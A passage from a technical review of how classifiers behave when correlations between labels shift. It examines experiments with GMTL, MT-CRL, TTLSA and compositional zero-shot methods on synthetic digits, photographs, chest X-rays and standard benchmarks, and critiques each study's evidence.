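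The researchers build the causal graph into the data by choosing the labels first and then producing the input from them by a fixed rule, so p(x | y, y′) stays the same. The experiments can therefore show what training does when data have this structure, but not whether natural data have it. Hu and colleagues say they made artificial datasets because existing multitask datasets do not come with known changes in the hidden cause.

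*MultiTab* (2025) describes a generator of artificial tables whose label correlations researchers can tune, but this generator does not produce target shift as defined here. It computes each label from the input with a formula and adds noise, so the causal arrows run from the input to the labels. Changing the correlation means changing the formulas, which also changes p(y | x).

### An input that is a single number

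In the simplest experiment, by Makino and colleagues, the input x is a single number. The main label y and a second label y′ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x follows a Gaussian centred at 2y + y′. The four label pairs therefore have centres at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since y is 0 for the first two centres and 1 for the others, a classifier needs only one threshold on x, predicting 0 below it and 1 above it.

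In their simulation, Makino and colleagues vary the covariance of the labels directly, without an explicit season. Moving it from −0.2 to 0.2 raises the share of examples where the labels agree from 10 to 90 percent. They compare the ordinary decision boundary with a joint one. The ordinary boundary separates the values of x where y = 0 is more probable from those where y = 1 is. The joint boundary comes from GMTL with α = 1, which picks the label pair with the highest p(x | y, y′). Both use the exact Gaussians, so the experiment does not test the approximation that GMTL makes with neural networks.

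The paper gives the variance as 0.4 for the two lower Gaussians and 0.6 for the two upper ones. With those variances, the joint boundary would be at about 1.55, but the paper's plot shows boundaries between roughly 1.42 and 1.49. The plot fits if 0.4 and 0.6 are standard deviations, which give these values:

| Covariance | Labels agree | Ordinary boundary | Joint boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10% | 1.49 | 1.49 |
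| 0 | 50% | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The ordinary boundary moves because of the outer Gaussians. When the labels usually agree, most examples come from the centres at 0 and 3. A value such as 1.45 is far from both, but the Gaussian at 3 is wider and produces such values more often, which makes y = 1 more probable. If all four Gaussians had the same width, the two sides would balance and the ordinary boundary would stay at 1.5 for every covariance. The small gap between the boundaries at zero covariance arises instead because GMTL selects the best pair, while the ordinary rule adds the probabilities of both pairs with the same y.

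The shift in the boundary has little effect on accuracy. At a covariance of 0.2, both boundaries classify 98.2 percent of examples correctly. If the covariance then changes to −0.2, the old ordinary boundary at 1.42 is 85.8 percent accurate and the joint one 86.1 percent. Nearly all of the drop occurs because the centres closest to the boundary, at 1 and 2, have become common. A classifier can therefore become much less accurate after target shift even if it never relied on the link between the labels. Measuring that reliance requires comparing classifiers on the same new data.

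### Two noisy measurements

The two labels in that example affect the same number. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case where each label affects a separate part of the input. The labels are two numbers with a correlation of 0.8, which the researchers attribute to a common cause. Each measurement equals one of the numbers plus noise, and the paper's results imply that the noise has a tenth of the labels' variance.

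To predict the first number, ordinary linear regression adds 0.81 times that number's own measurement to 0.14 times the other measurement. This explains 91.9 percent of the variance in data like the training set, but only 87.6 percent when the numbers are uncorrelated and about 83 percent when their correlation is −0.8. A model that uses only the number's own measurement explains 90.9 percent in all three cases. Using the other measurement therefore gains 1 percentage point while the correlation lasts, but loses 3.3 points when it disappears and more than 7 when it reverses.

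Funke and colleagues also use this example to compare two ways of removing the link, both of which give each label its own part of the model's internal representation. A common approach is to make the two parts independent, but here the resulting model explains only 69.8 percent of the variance in the training data and 65.0 percent when the labels are uncorrelated. The approach fails because good predictions of two correlated numbers are themselves correlated. Their proposed method requires independence only among examples that have the same value of one label, and it achieves the steady 90.9 percent.

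A change in correlation harmed ordinary regression most when the training correlation was strong and the noise was moderate. Each measurement is almost sufficient by itself when there is little noise, and neither is much use when there is a lot. This agrees with the earlier result that an ideal hat classifier relies on the scarf mainly in ambiguous photographs.

### Single-task and multitask networks

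Hu and colleagues tested whether trained neural networks use the wrong part of the input, and whether multitask training makes this worse. They built two datasets:

- **Multi-SEM** has two yes-or-no labels, each of which determines the centre of its own Gaussian part of the input. The probability that the labels agree differs between the training and test data.
- **Multi-MNIST** places two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to name the left digit and the right one. The label pairs in the test data never occur in the training data.

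The second design leaves some label pairs out of training entirely, rather than only changing their frequencies. In the version that Hu and colleagues used to compare methods, 60 percent of the possible pairs appear in training, so a left digit occurs with only six of the ten right digits on average. A network can learn to rule out the other four, but in the test images the correct right digit is always one of them.

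Hu and colleagues measured reliance on the wrong part with a "spurious score". They calculated how strongly the network's output for the correct label responds to a small change in each part of the input, and averaged the absolute size of this gradient over the data. The score is the share of the total that belongs to the other task's part:

spurious score = Σ gradients for the other task's part / Σ gradients for all parts

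A score of 0 means that the network ignores the other task's part, and 0.5 means that it responds equally to both.

| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, multitask | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 93.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Validation accuracy | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

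The multitask networks fitted the training data slightly better than the single-task networks but were 2.4 and 2.8 points less accurate on the validation data. Difficulty in training two tasks together therefore does not explain their lower validation accuracy. The multitask networks also had higher spurious scores, although on Multi-MNIST the single-task network's score was most of the multitask network's.

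### How to read the spurious score

Even the ideal classifier for the training data has a positive score when the labels are correlated. Suppose two labels agree 68 percent of the time, as hats and scarves do in the season collection, and both parts of the input are equally informative about their own labels. The other part can then have up to 36 percent of the influence of the main part, according to the formula for the ideal classifier's log-odds, so the score is at most 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26. A score of 0.246 could therefore be optimal for one training correlation and excessive for another. Limited data can also produce a positive score when the labels are independent. Training the same networks on independent labels would show how much of the score comes from the correlation.

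Gradients can also be misleading about which parts of an image a network uses. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained networks on images made of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and the other with a meaningless pattern. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. The networks were 99.99 percent accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in other images.

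When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The digits in Multi-MNIST also have fixed positions, so misleading gradients probably do not explain its scores. The score would be harder to trust for photographs in which hats and scarves appear in different places. With artificial data, one can also check reliance more directly by replacing the left digit and counting how often the prediction for the right digit changes.

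### From two tasks to eight

Hu and colleagues also report results for up to eight tasks. The last column below gives the score of a network that responds equally to every task's part of the input. That column is not from the paper.

| Tasks | Accuracy, single-task | Accuracy, multitask | Score, single-task | Score, multitask | Score with equal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 84.6% | 0.261 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
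| 4 | 84.8% | 82.4% | 0.314 | 0.391 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 82.7% | 78.5% | 0.385 | 0.475 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 79.7% | 71.9% | 0.435 | 0.594 | 0.875 |

The paper labels these results Multi-SEM, but the figures for two tasks are identical to those for Multi-MNIST in the earlier comparison, so it is unclear which dataset the trend describes.

The score rises partly because its definition counts another part of the input as spurious for each added task. The multitask score is about two-thirds of the equal-response score with both two and eight tasks. The accuracies are stronger evidence that extra tasks do harm. With two tasks, multitask networks were 2.8 points less accurate than single-task networks, and with eight the gap was 7.8 points.

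### A remedy that separates the tasks

Hu and colleagues propose Multi-Task Causal Representation Learning (MT-CRL) to reduce this reliance. It divides the shared part of the network into modules, penalises correlations between their outputs and learns which modules each task should use. Another penalty discourages connections whose usefulness differs between the training and validation data. This penalty uses validation labels, so Hu and colleagues gave the competing methods the validation data as extra training examples.

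Across five datasets, MT-CRL improved on ordinary multitask training by an average of 5.5 percent in relative terms, or 3.0 percent without the penalty that compares training and validation data. The best competing methods, which reduce conflicts between tasks during training, gained 3.5 percent. On Multi-MNIST, MT-CRL raised accuracy from about 84.6 to 91.5 percent. This gain is stronger evidence about target-causing confounding than the average gain, because the other datasets contain real films, rooms and streets, split by attributes such as release date or building, and nobody knows how much the hidden causes of their labels differ between the splits.

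### Two similar digits, partly hidden

Multi-MNIST test images differ from the training images in label correlation and also include label pairs absent from training. Funke and colleagues designed a two-digit experiment that can vary the correlation without introducing new pairs. They used only threes and eights, which look alike when partly covered. In the training images the two digits usually matched, and the test images ranged from always matching to never matching. They also varied how much of each digit was hidden and trained a network on uncorrelated digits for comparison.

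When little of the digits was hidden, ordinary training did well. When more was hidden, its accuracy fell as the test correlation moved away from the training correlation. Networks trained with the conditional independence requirement were more stable. Because the two digits are equally easy to learn and neither is an obvious shortcut, the experiment supports the explanation that networks use one label to compensate for missing information about the other.

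### Coloured digits

Sun and colleagues chose labels that differ in difficulty. In their version of Colored MNIST, the main label is whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9, and the auxiliary label is whether it is red or green, which is much easier to recognise than its shape. They mixed two extreme distributions in steps of 5 percentage points to produce 21 test distributions. In one extreme, each colour is tied to one class, and in the other, the colours are swapped. They trained on a mixture of 95 percent of one extreme and 5 percent of the other.

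They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen example of one class a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen example of the other. Averaged over four runs, the results formed three groups:

- **Ordinary training** got steadily worse as the test distribution moved away from the training distribution.
- **Balanced training** gave nearly the same AUC on all 21 distributions. Sun and colleagues balanced the data either by subsampling or by logit adjustment, and logit adjustment did better.
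- **Adapted models**, which used TTLSA to estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled images, formed a U-shaped curve. They did best at the two extremes and only matched balanced training in the middle, where colour and class are independent.

Subsampling probably did worse because it keeps only about a tenth of these training images. Each of the two rare combinations makes up about 2.5 percent of them, and subsampling reduces the two common combinations to the same size.

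The U-shape arises because colour is informative about the class at both extremes but not in the middle. At either extreme, a classifier that has learned which colour goes with which class can identify the class from colour alone. The season calculation gave the same pattern for a classifier with the correct label frequencies.

Batches of 64 unlabelled images were enough to produce the U-shape, and batches of 512 brought the results closer to those of a model given the true frequencies. Small batches are enough here, unlike in the earlier example with the weak hat cue, because colour is unmistakable and most digits are legible. The pattern was similar when Sun and colleagues replaced the neural network with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small trees.

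Classifiers trained in the ordinary way deteriorated on Colored MNIST even though nothing covered the digits, whereas Funke and colleagues saw a clear effect only when they hid parts of their digits. An ideal classifier for the training mixture would let colour change the odds of a class by a factor of at most 19, which rarely matters when the digit's shape is clear. The deterioration may therefore come partly from a tendency to rely too much on whichever feature is easier to learn. The two studies also used different networks, correlations and performance measures, so comparing them cannot show how much of the deterioration this tendency explains.

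## Experiments on real data with altered label frequencies

Researchers cannot change the season in which real photographs were taken, but they can change how much weight they give each combination of labels. For example, giving more weight to test photographs of people with a hat and no scarf simulates a collection in which that combination is more common. Makino and colleagues tested GMTL this way. Sun and colleagues tested TTLSA on chest X-rays that they selected to have particular label frequencies, and on four standard benchmarks.

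### Photographs of people and rooms

Makino and colleagues used two datasets. Attributes of People has 8,035 photographs, about half of them for testing, with up to nine yes-or-no labels each. Many labels are missing, so they kept the three pairs that annotators had most often recorded together: hat and long sleeves, long hair and hat, and glasses and hat. Taskonomy contains images of indoor scenes, each labelled with one of 100 object classes and one of 64 scene classes. They used 548,785 of these images for training and 90,658 for testing. Each label in a pair served as the main label in one task, which makes eight tasks across the two datasets.

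The experiments compared four ways of training, all based on the image network ResNet-50. The simplest trains a separate network for each label. Shared trunk networks share all layers except the final one, while cross-stitch networks mix the internal signals of two trained networks at every layer. The fourth is a joint discriminative classifier with four classes, which the experiments included only for Attributes of People because Taskonomy has too many label combinations.

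Multitask training by itself helped little on the original test sets. Separate networks reached an accuracy of 91.7 percent for hats and 74.9 percent for objects. Cross-stitch networks did about as well, and shared trunk networks were 4 points worse on objects.

### Simulating target shift

To simulate new label frequencies q(y, y′), Makino and colleagues gave each test image the weight q(y, y′)/p(y, y′), where p(y, y′) is the frequency of its label pair in the original test set. The weighted accuracy is then

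Σ q(y, y′) A(y, y′), summed over the label pairs

where A(y, y′) is the accuracy on images with that pair of labels. Suppose a hat classifier is right about 90 percent of people who wear both a hat and a scarf or neither, and 60 percent of those who wear only one. With the season frequencies of 0.34 and 0.16, its accuracy is 80 percent. With the frequencies reversed, it is 70 percent. Four numbers therefore determine a two-label classifier's result on every simulated test set.

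The weights do not alter any photograph, so p(x | y, y′), the distribution of photographs given both labels, is the same in every simulated test set by construction. The experiment can measure how much GMTL helps when this stability assumption holds, but not whether it holds between two real collections.

The researchers generated the new frequencies by shuffling some of the old ones and multiplying each by random noise. At the strongest setting, a typical draw changed a frequency by a factor of about 150, so for pairs of yes-or-no labels, many of the simulated test sets must have consisted mostly of one combination.

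The researchers measured the severity of each shift with weighted Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of frequencies rank the label combinations and gives some ranks more weight than others. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and −1 if it reverses. They preferred a ranking measure because a shift does the most damage when it changes which class is most common. For example, if a label's frequency is 60 percent, always guessing that label is still usually right after a rise to 80 percent but usually wrong after a fall to 40 percent, although both changes are 20 points.

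### Results with the best α

For each of five ranges of τ, Makino and colleagues found the α with the highest accuracy and compared it with α = 0, the ordinary multitask rule. When the shift was more severe, the best α was larger and improved accuracy more. Across all tasks and methods, the correlation between τ and the best α was −0.847, which is negative because a low τ means a severe shift.

In the most severe range, the gains on Attributes of People reached roughly 20 to 30 percentage points for some attribute pairs, such as hat with long hair as the auxiliary label. On Taskonomy they were about 4 points. These gains come from very different shifts, since the most severe range ran from −1 to −0.6 on Attributes of People but only from −0.2 to 0.1 on Taskonomy.

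The exception was the task with long sleeves as the main label and hat as the auxiliary one, where accuracy rose as the shift became more severe and GMTL gained less than 1 point. Since the simulated accuracy is a weighted average of four fixed accuracies, the classifier must have done better on some rare combinations than on common ones. The researchers conclude that their way of simulating and measuring shift does not work for this task.

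The results were similar for all four training methods. Separate networks benefited too, so GMTL does not depend on shared parameters. The four-class network did not use the product approximation, so its similar results suggest that the approximation did little harm on Attributes of People. None of these networks models the photographs, so the gains come from changing the assumed label frequencies, not from generative modelling in the usual sense.

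### What the choice of α guarantees

Makino and colleagues chose the best α using accuracy on the simulated test sets themselves. Because α = 0 was among the candidates, GMTL could not do worse than the ordinary rule in any range of τ. They acknowledge this advantage and say they wanted to study the rule separately from the problem of choosing α. Picking the best of several values also makes chance differences look like gains, though this could hardly account for 20 points.

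The correlation of −0.847 also results partly from the design. No α between 0 and 1 can reverse the ranking of the label combinations, so when the true ranking has reversed, equal frequencies (α = 1) come closest. Makino and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence of robustness to target-causing confounding. It is better evidence that the rule behaves as derived, because the weighting changes label frequencies without reference to any shared cause.

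The main results combine five training runs but have no error bars. Repeating the training does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few test photographs. If a rare combination of labels has 40 test photographs and the classifier gets about 90 percent of them right, the standard error of that accuracy is about 5 percentage points. A severe shift in label frequencies can give those photographs most of the weight in the overall accuracy.

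Makino and colleagues also tested their suggestion of raising α until accuracy on validation data falls by a preset amount, which requires no information about the new label frequencies. For every task except long sleeves, this reduced accuracy slightly on the original frequencies but raised it considerably under severe shifts. Accuracy under these shifts rose by roughly 20 points for long hair with hat as the auxiliary label. The large gains therefore do not depend on knowing the best α.

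The loss can exceed the budget when label frequencies change. Suppose a higher α lowers performance by 4 points on a label combination that makes up half the images and raises it by 2 points on the rest. The overall loss is 1 point, but it grows to 3.4 points in a collection where that combination makes up 90 percent of the images.

### Would correcting one label be enough?

Makino and colleagues compared GMTL only with the ordinary rule. They mention that weighting the training examples by 1/p(y, y′)^α could in principle achieve the same invariance, but they did not test it. They also did not test a correction for the frequency of the main label alone. This omission matters because their simulated shifts change that frequency as well as the link between the labels.

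Suppose that 20 percent of people wear hats, that wearing a hat is independent of wearing glasses, and that a hat cue appears in 70 percent of photographs with a hat and 30 percent of those without. Even when the cue is present, the probability of a hat is only 37 percent, so the ordinary rule never predicts a hat. If the share of people wearing hats rises to 80 percent, the rule's accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent. GMTL with α = 1 predicts a hat exactly when the cue is present, and is 70 percent accurate on both collections. It is 50 points more accurate than the ordinary rule on the new collection even though the labels are independent, and dividing by the frequency of hats alone would give the same gain.

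*A generalized approach to label shift* makes a comparison of this kind using intensive-care records. The main label is a disease, and the second variable is whether the patient is over 60. Unlike the auxiliary label in GMTL, age is known for new patients too. In one experiment, 10 percent of patients in each age group had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in the training data. In the new data, the figure was still 10 percent for younger patients but 80 percent for older ones.

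The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the disease. An uncorrected logistic regression scored 52 percent. Using EM to estimate only the overall frequency of the disease raised this to 64 percent, and estimating a separate frequency for each age group raised it to 84 percent. When the new figure for older patients was only 40 percent, the three methods scored 53, 60 and 64 percent.

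Correcting the relationship between the two variables can therefore help much more than correcting one frequency. But the 84 percent is weak evidence of how well the method uses the medical measurements, because if the two age groups are equally common, predicting the disease for everyone over 60 and no one else would score 85 percent. The method successfully detected from unlabelled records that older patients had become much more likely to have the disease.

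### Chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues changed the link between two labels without changing how common either label was. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The main label was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the auxiliary label was the patient's sex. They varied the link in the same way as in their Colored MNIST experiment. Each test distribution had 512 images, and no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

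Sex was easier to recognise than effusion, probably because breasts are often visible in frontal X-rays. A logistic regression on features from a pretrained X-ray network had an AUC of 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion. Sex could therefore serve as a shortcut, like the colour of the digits.

As on Colored MNIST, ordinary training did worse as the link moved away from its training value, and the adapted models did best overall. The ranking was the same when Sun and colleagues trained a network on the X-rays themselves, although every method had a lower AUC.

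A change in the frequency of effusion cannot explain this decline, so the result is stronger evidence than the GMTL results that a link between labels can mislead a classifier on real images. But the researchers imposed the link by selecting images according to their labels, which again keeps p(x | y, y′) fixed. A hospital with different patients might also have different scanners, which could change that distribution.

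### Four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also used four datasets with existing training and test sets:

- **CelebA** has photographs of celebrities. The main label is whether the person is blond, and the auxiliary label is their sex.
- **Waterbirds** has pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water.
- **MultiNLI** has pairs of sentences. The main label is whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the auxiliary label is whether negation words are present.
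- **CivilComments** has online comments. The main label is whether a comment is toxic, and the auxiliary label is whether it concerns a minority group.

The comparison includes subsampling and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the network to do well on whichever label combination has the highest loss. Each cell in the table below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. In the last column, the worst-group accuracy is for logit adjustment alone and the average accuracy is for the full TTLSA method.

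| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | Logit adjustment; TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.8; 95.9 | 87.4; 94.7 | 87.1; 93.4 | 84.7; 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.8; 93.2 | 88.0; 93.1 | 88.9; 93.5 | 88.4; 95.2 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6; 82.7 | 76.8; 81.2 | 67.9; 72.2 | 76.3; 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 68.2; 88.0 | 79.7; 84.5 | 76.6; 79.6 | 79.3; 85.0 |

Logit adjustment raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 2.6 to 11.1 points across all four datasets. It was never the best method, but it came within 0.5 points of the best on three datasets and within 2.7 on CelebA. Correcting label frequencies in the loss therefore works about as well as other ways of balancing the data. Subsampling lost more than 10 points of average accuracy on MultiNLI.

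The two figures in a cell come from different models, because Sun and colleagues tuned each method once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. The difference can be large. On CelebA, the ordinarily trained model tuned for average accuracy correctly classified only 40 percent of blond men, the rarest combination. Tuned the same way, TTLSA reached 47 percent and group DRO 69 percent. TTLSA adapts to test data in which blond men are still rare, so adapting does little to favour them.

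Adaptation clearly raised average accuracy only on Waterbirds, the one dataset where rare combinations became much more common. The most common combination made up 73 percent of the training data, but no combination exceeded 39 percent of the test data. TTLSA gained 2 points on average over ordinary training. With both methods tuned for average accuracy, TTLSA raised accuracy on water birds against land backgrounds from 81 to 88 percent and lost almost nothing on land birds against land backgrounds.

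On CivilComments, ordinary training had a higher average than TTLSA, 88.0 percent against 85.0 percent. The largest combination made up 55 percent of the training data and 65 percent of the test data. Sun and colleagues suggest that this increase favoured ordinary training because it had learned features suited to the majority. With perfect probabilities and frequencies, TTLSA would be at least as accurate as ordinary training, so its lower average must come from the features it learned or from errors in its estimates.

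The accuracies for each combination also suggest that the link between the labels was not the main problem in CivilComments. Ordinary training, tuned for average accuracy, correctly classified about 96 percent of non-toxic comments, whether or not they concerned a minority group. It correctly classified only 52 percent of toxic comments that concerned a minority group and 55 percent of those that did not. Accuracy thus differed mainly between toxic and non-toxic comments, so improved worst-group accuracy can reflect a correction for rare classes, as in the example with hats and glasses. On CelebA, by contrast, accuracy differed widely among blond people, at 86 percent for women and 40 percent for men.

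### X-ray models that use one finding to predict another

In these experiments, the researchers changed the label frequencies themselves or used benchmarks with a known imbalance. Medical images provide some evidence about links between labels that occur naturally. *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022) reports that a classifier of chest CT scans identified atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, better when the patient also had an effusion. Some models use such links by design. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) describes a network that raises or lowers its score for one finding according to the others. Its average AUC on held-out images was 0.926, but such a test does not measure how the network performs when the links change.

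In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited X-rays to test whether models rely on other findings when predicting a given one. Their image generator added one finding, such as a lung mass, to an X-ray of a healthy chest, and they recorded how the predictions for other findings changed. All four models they tested raised their predictions for findings that the edit was not meant to add. Even the least affected model, Ark+, raised its predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles when the generator added a lung mass.

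Some of these changes may have been correct. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92 percent of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs (edema), and in 35 to 50 percent of those edited to show other conditions. The evidence is more convincing for pairs of findings with little medical connection to each other, such as edema and a hernia.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on real and edited X-rays together. On CheXpert, which they had not used for training, the AUC for an enlarged heart was 0.798, compared with 0.734 for a similar network trained only on real images. On another external dataset, AUC improved for five of six findings and fell slightly for lung masses. Part of the gain may come from the extra images, since the generator had learned from a different hospital's data. Each edit added only one finding, which made one label evidence against another in the training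 data, as in the example of the free hat or free scarf. The new network therefore tended to underestimate other findings when one was present.

### Do label correlations differ between real sites?

There is little direct evidence. In a good test, the same annotators would label images from several hospitals, and researchers would compare the joint label frequencies and check whether correcting for the differences improves accuracy. Each available study does only part of this.

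Patterns of disease differ between populations. *Exploring multimorbidity profiles in middle-aged inpatients*, which did not involve classifiers, found more varied combinations of diseases among hospital patients in China than in the United Kingdom. Combinations involving digestive and genitourinary diseases were more specific to the British patients. Differences in who goes to hospital and how doctors record diagnoses could contribute to these findings.

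*Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairs of findings occur together at different rates in different chest X-ray datasets. But the datasets also follow different labelling rules. *BB-GCN* (2023) reports an average of 1.6 findings per image in ChestX-ray14. The average for CheXpert is 2.9 if uncertain findings count as present and 2.3 if they count as absent. With uncertain findings counted as present, *C²A* (2026) reports that 64 percent of CheXpert images with consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, also show atelectasis. Part of a difference between sites could therefore come from their labelling rules.

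Annotators can disagree even about the same images. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), one annotator saw an enlarged heart in 23.5 percent of about 650 X-rays and another in 3.2 percent. If two hospitals each relied on one of these annotators, their label frequencies would differ greatly even with identical patients. Estimating the new frequencies from unlabelled images may not solve this. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the new site's annotation standard did not include one of the classes. A method derived from EM failed to detect this, and the correction had to come from the site's documentation.

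Jeong and colleagues also tested whether information about label combinations helps a classifier adapt to a new dataset. Their method uses the classifier's predictions to estimate which findings usually occur together, then gives less weight to images with unusual predicted combinations while adjusting the network. Across six pairs of training and test datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.721 without adaptation to 0.747. A simpler method, which only recalculates the network's internal averages and variances on the new images, reached 0.739. Most of the gain therefore did not require information about label combinations, which suggests that differences in the images themselves mattered more.

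Label correlations can also change over time. In *Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on older news articles and tested them on newer ones. Mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the correct labels, fell by 13.1 points for a standard language model and by 4.2 for their causal method. The topics and language of the articles both changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of label correlations.

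Hospitals can also leave traces in the images. *PadChest* (2019) describes an earlier study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise the hospital system and department an X-ray came from, and adjusted their predictions to how common the disease was there. Like the winter light through the window, the hospital then influences the input directly, and correcting the label frequencies cannot fully remove that influence.

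## Experiments with label combinations missing from training

In most of the experiments so far, every label combination occurred at least a few times in training. The extreme case of target shift is a combination that never occurs in training but does later, like the digit pairs in the Multi-MNIST test images. The classifier has trained on examples of each label but not on examples of both together.

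### A frequency of zero

Suppose nobody in the training photographs wears a hat without a scarf, and the other three combinations are equally common. The hat cue is still right 60 percent of the time and the scarf cue 90 percent. A training photograph with the hat cue but no scarf cue has only a 13 percent chance of showing a hat, because most photographs without the scarf cue show someone with no scarf, and therefore no hat. The ideal classifier for these data predicts a hat only when both cues are present. Both cues appear in 6 percent of photographs of people wearing a hat but no scarf, so the classifier would miss the hat in the other 94 percent.

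The earlier corrections fail when a label combination is missing from training. For that combination, p(y, y′ | x) is zero for every photograph and p(y, y′) is also zero, so their ratio is undefined. Reweighting can't help because there are no photographs of the combination to weight. Adding a pseudocount would make the combination's score depend on the number chosen.

The missing quantity is p(x | y, y′) for people with a hat and no scarf. One has to extrapolate it from the other combinations, and the data alone do not show how. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, prove this for a regression problem in materials science, where the measured materials contain element A or element B but never both. The product of the two amounts is zero for every measured material, so adding any multiple of this product to a model leaves the model's fit unchanged but alters its predictions for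 materials with both elements. More measurements of the same kind cannot determine the right multiple. Similarly, photographs of the other three groups cannot reveal an effect that occurs only when someone wears a hat without a scarf. Any method that recognises the missing combination has to assume something about how the labels combine.

### An unseen pair as an intervention

In *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020) gave an early causal account of this problem for images labelled with an attribute and an object. In their graph, both labels cause the image, and a hidden confounder links the labels in the training data. For example, European swans are white and Australian ones are black, so a collection of European photographs links "white" with "swan".

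Atzmon and colleagues treat an image of an unseen pair as the result of an intervention that sets both labels, regardless of what usually determines them. They recognise the image by finding the intervention that most probably produced it. Because the confounder affects the image only through the labels, p(x | do(y, y′)) equals p(x | y, y′), so the answer is the pair with the highest joint likelihood. GMTL with α = 1 is meant to find the same pair, but it divides by label frequencies, whereas Atzmon and colleagues model the image features.

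In their model, each attribute has a prototype in one space of "core features", and each object has a prototype in another. Neural networks estimate an image's attribute and object features, and another network predicts image features from a pair of prototypes. The score of a pair is the sum of three squared distances: from the estimated attribute features to the attribute's prototype, from the estimated object features to the object's prototype, and from the actual image features to the predicted ones. The model chooses the pair with the lowest score. During training, a penalty discourages the estimated attribute features from varying with the object among images that share an attribute, and the estimated object features from varying with the attribute among images that share an object. Funke and colleagues later used a similar conditional independence requirement.

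The researchers rejected MIT-States, a common benchmark, because human raters' first choice of attribute matched the dataset's label only 32 percent of the time. They used Zappos, which has 33,000 photographs of shoes labelled by material and type, and AO-CLEVr, an artificial dataset they made from eight colours and three shapes. The next table gives accuracy on AO-CLEVr when half of the 24 colour-shape pairs were missing from training. In the last column, the models chose only among the missing pairs.

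| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Unseen pairs, restricted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for colour and shape | 84.5% | 18.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the independence penalty | 82.1% | 38.3% | 65.4% |
| Causal model | 83.8% | 47.1% | 71.6% |

The separate classifiers did far better when they could not choose a seen pair. Some of that improvement came from having half as many options, but it also suggests that the classifiers had learned useful features and were biased towards seen pairs. The independence penalty seems to have mainly reduced this bias, because it added 19 points in the ordinary test and only 4 in the restricted one. It also doubled a discriminative model's accuracy on unseen pairs, so the benefit did not depend on modelling the image features.

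On Zappos, the causal model correctly classified 26.6 percent of photographs of unseen pairs, compared with 22.6 percent for the best competing method. On seen pairs it did worse, with 39.7 percent correct compared with 55.3 percent for the best competing method. Another method did better than the causal model when the possible answers were restricted to unseen pairs.

The AO-CLEVr figures are optimistic because Atzmon and colleagues tuned their models on labelled images of the same "unseen" pairs they used for testing. They also ran a harder version with separate pairs for tuning. In its most difficult setting, the causal model was 15.7 percent accurate on unseen pairs, while the three competing methods scored between 3.0 and 9.1 percent.

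### Additive energies

Two of the three distances in that model involve only one label each. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, build their whole method, CRM, on terms of this kind. They assume that the joint likelihood has the form

p(x | y, y′) = exp(−E(x, y) − E′(x, y′)) / Z(y, y′)

An energy is a score that is low when the input fits the label. E measures how badly the photograph fits the hat label, and E′ how badly it fits the scarf label. For each combination of labels, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energies can be almost any functions, including large neural networks, but neither may depend on both labels. This form suits inputs that must meet two conditions at once, such as a photograph that must show a land bird and have water in the background.

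The assumption makes it possible to recover a missing combination. The scarf energy cancels when we subtract the log-likelihood for a scarf alone from the log-likelihood for both garments, which leaves the effect of the hat. Adding this to the log-likelihood for neither garment gives

log p(x | hat only) = log p(x | both) − log p(x | scarf only) + log p(x | neither) + constant

The energies of the two cues in the season example add because each cue depends on one garment. The constant is zero here, so one can multiply and divide the likelihoods directly.

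| Cues in the photograph | Both garments | Scarf only | Neither garment | Hat only, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Hat cue only | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Scarf cue only | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

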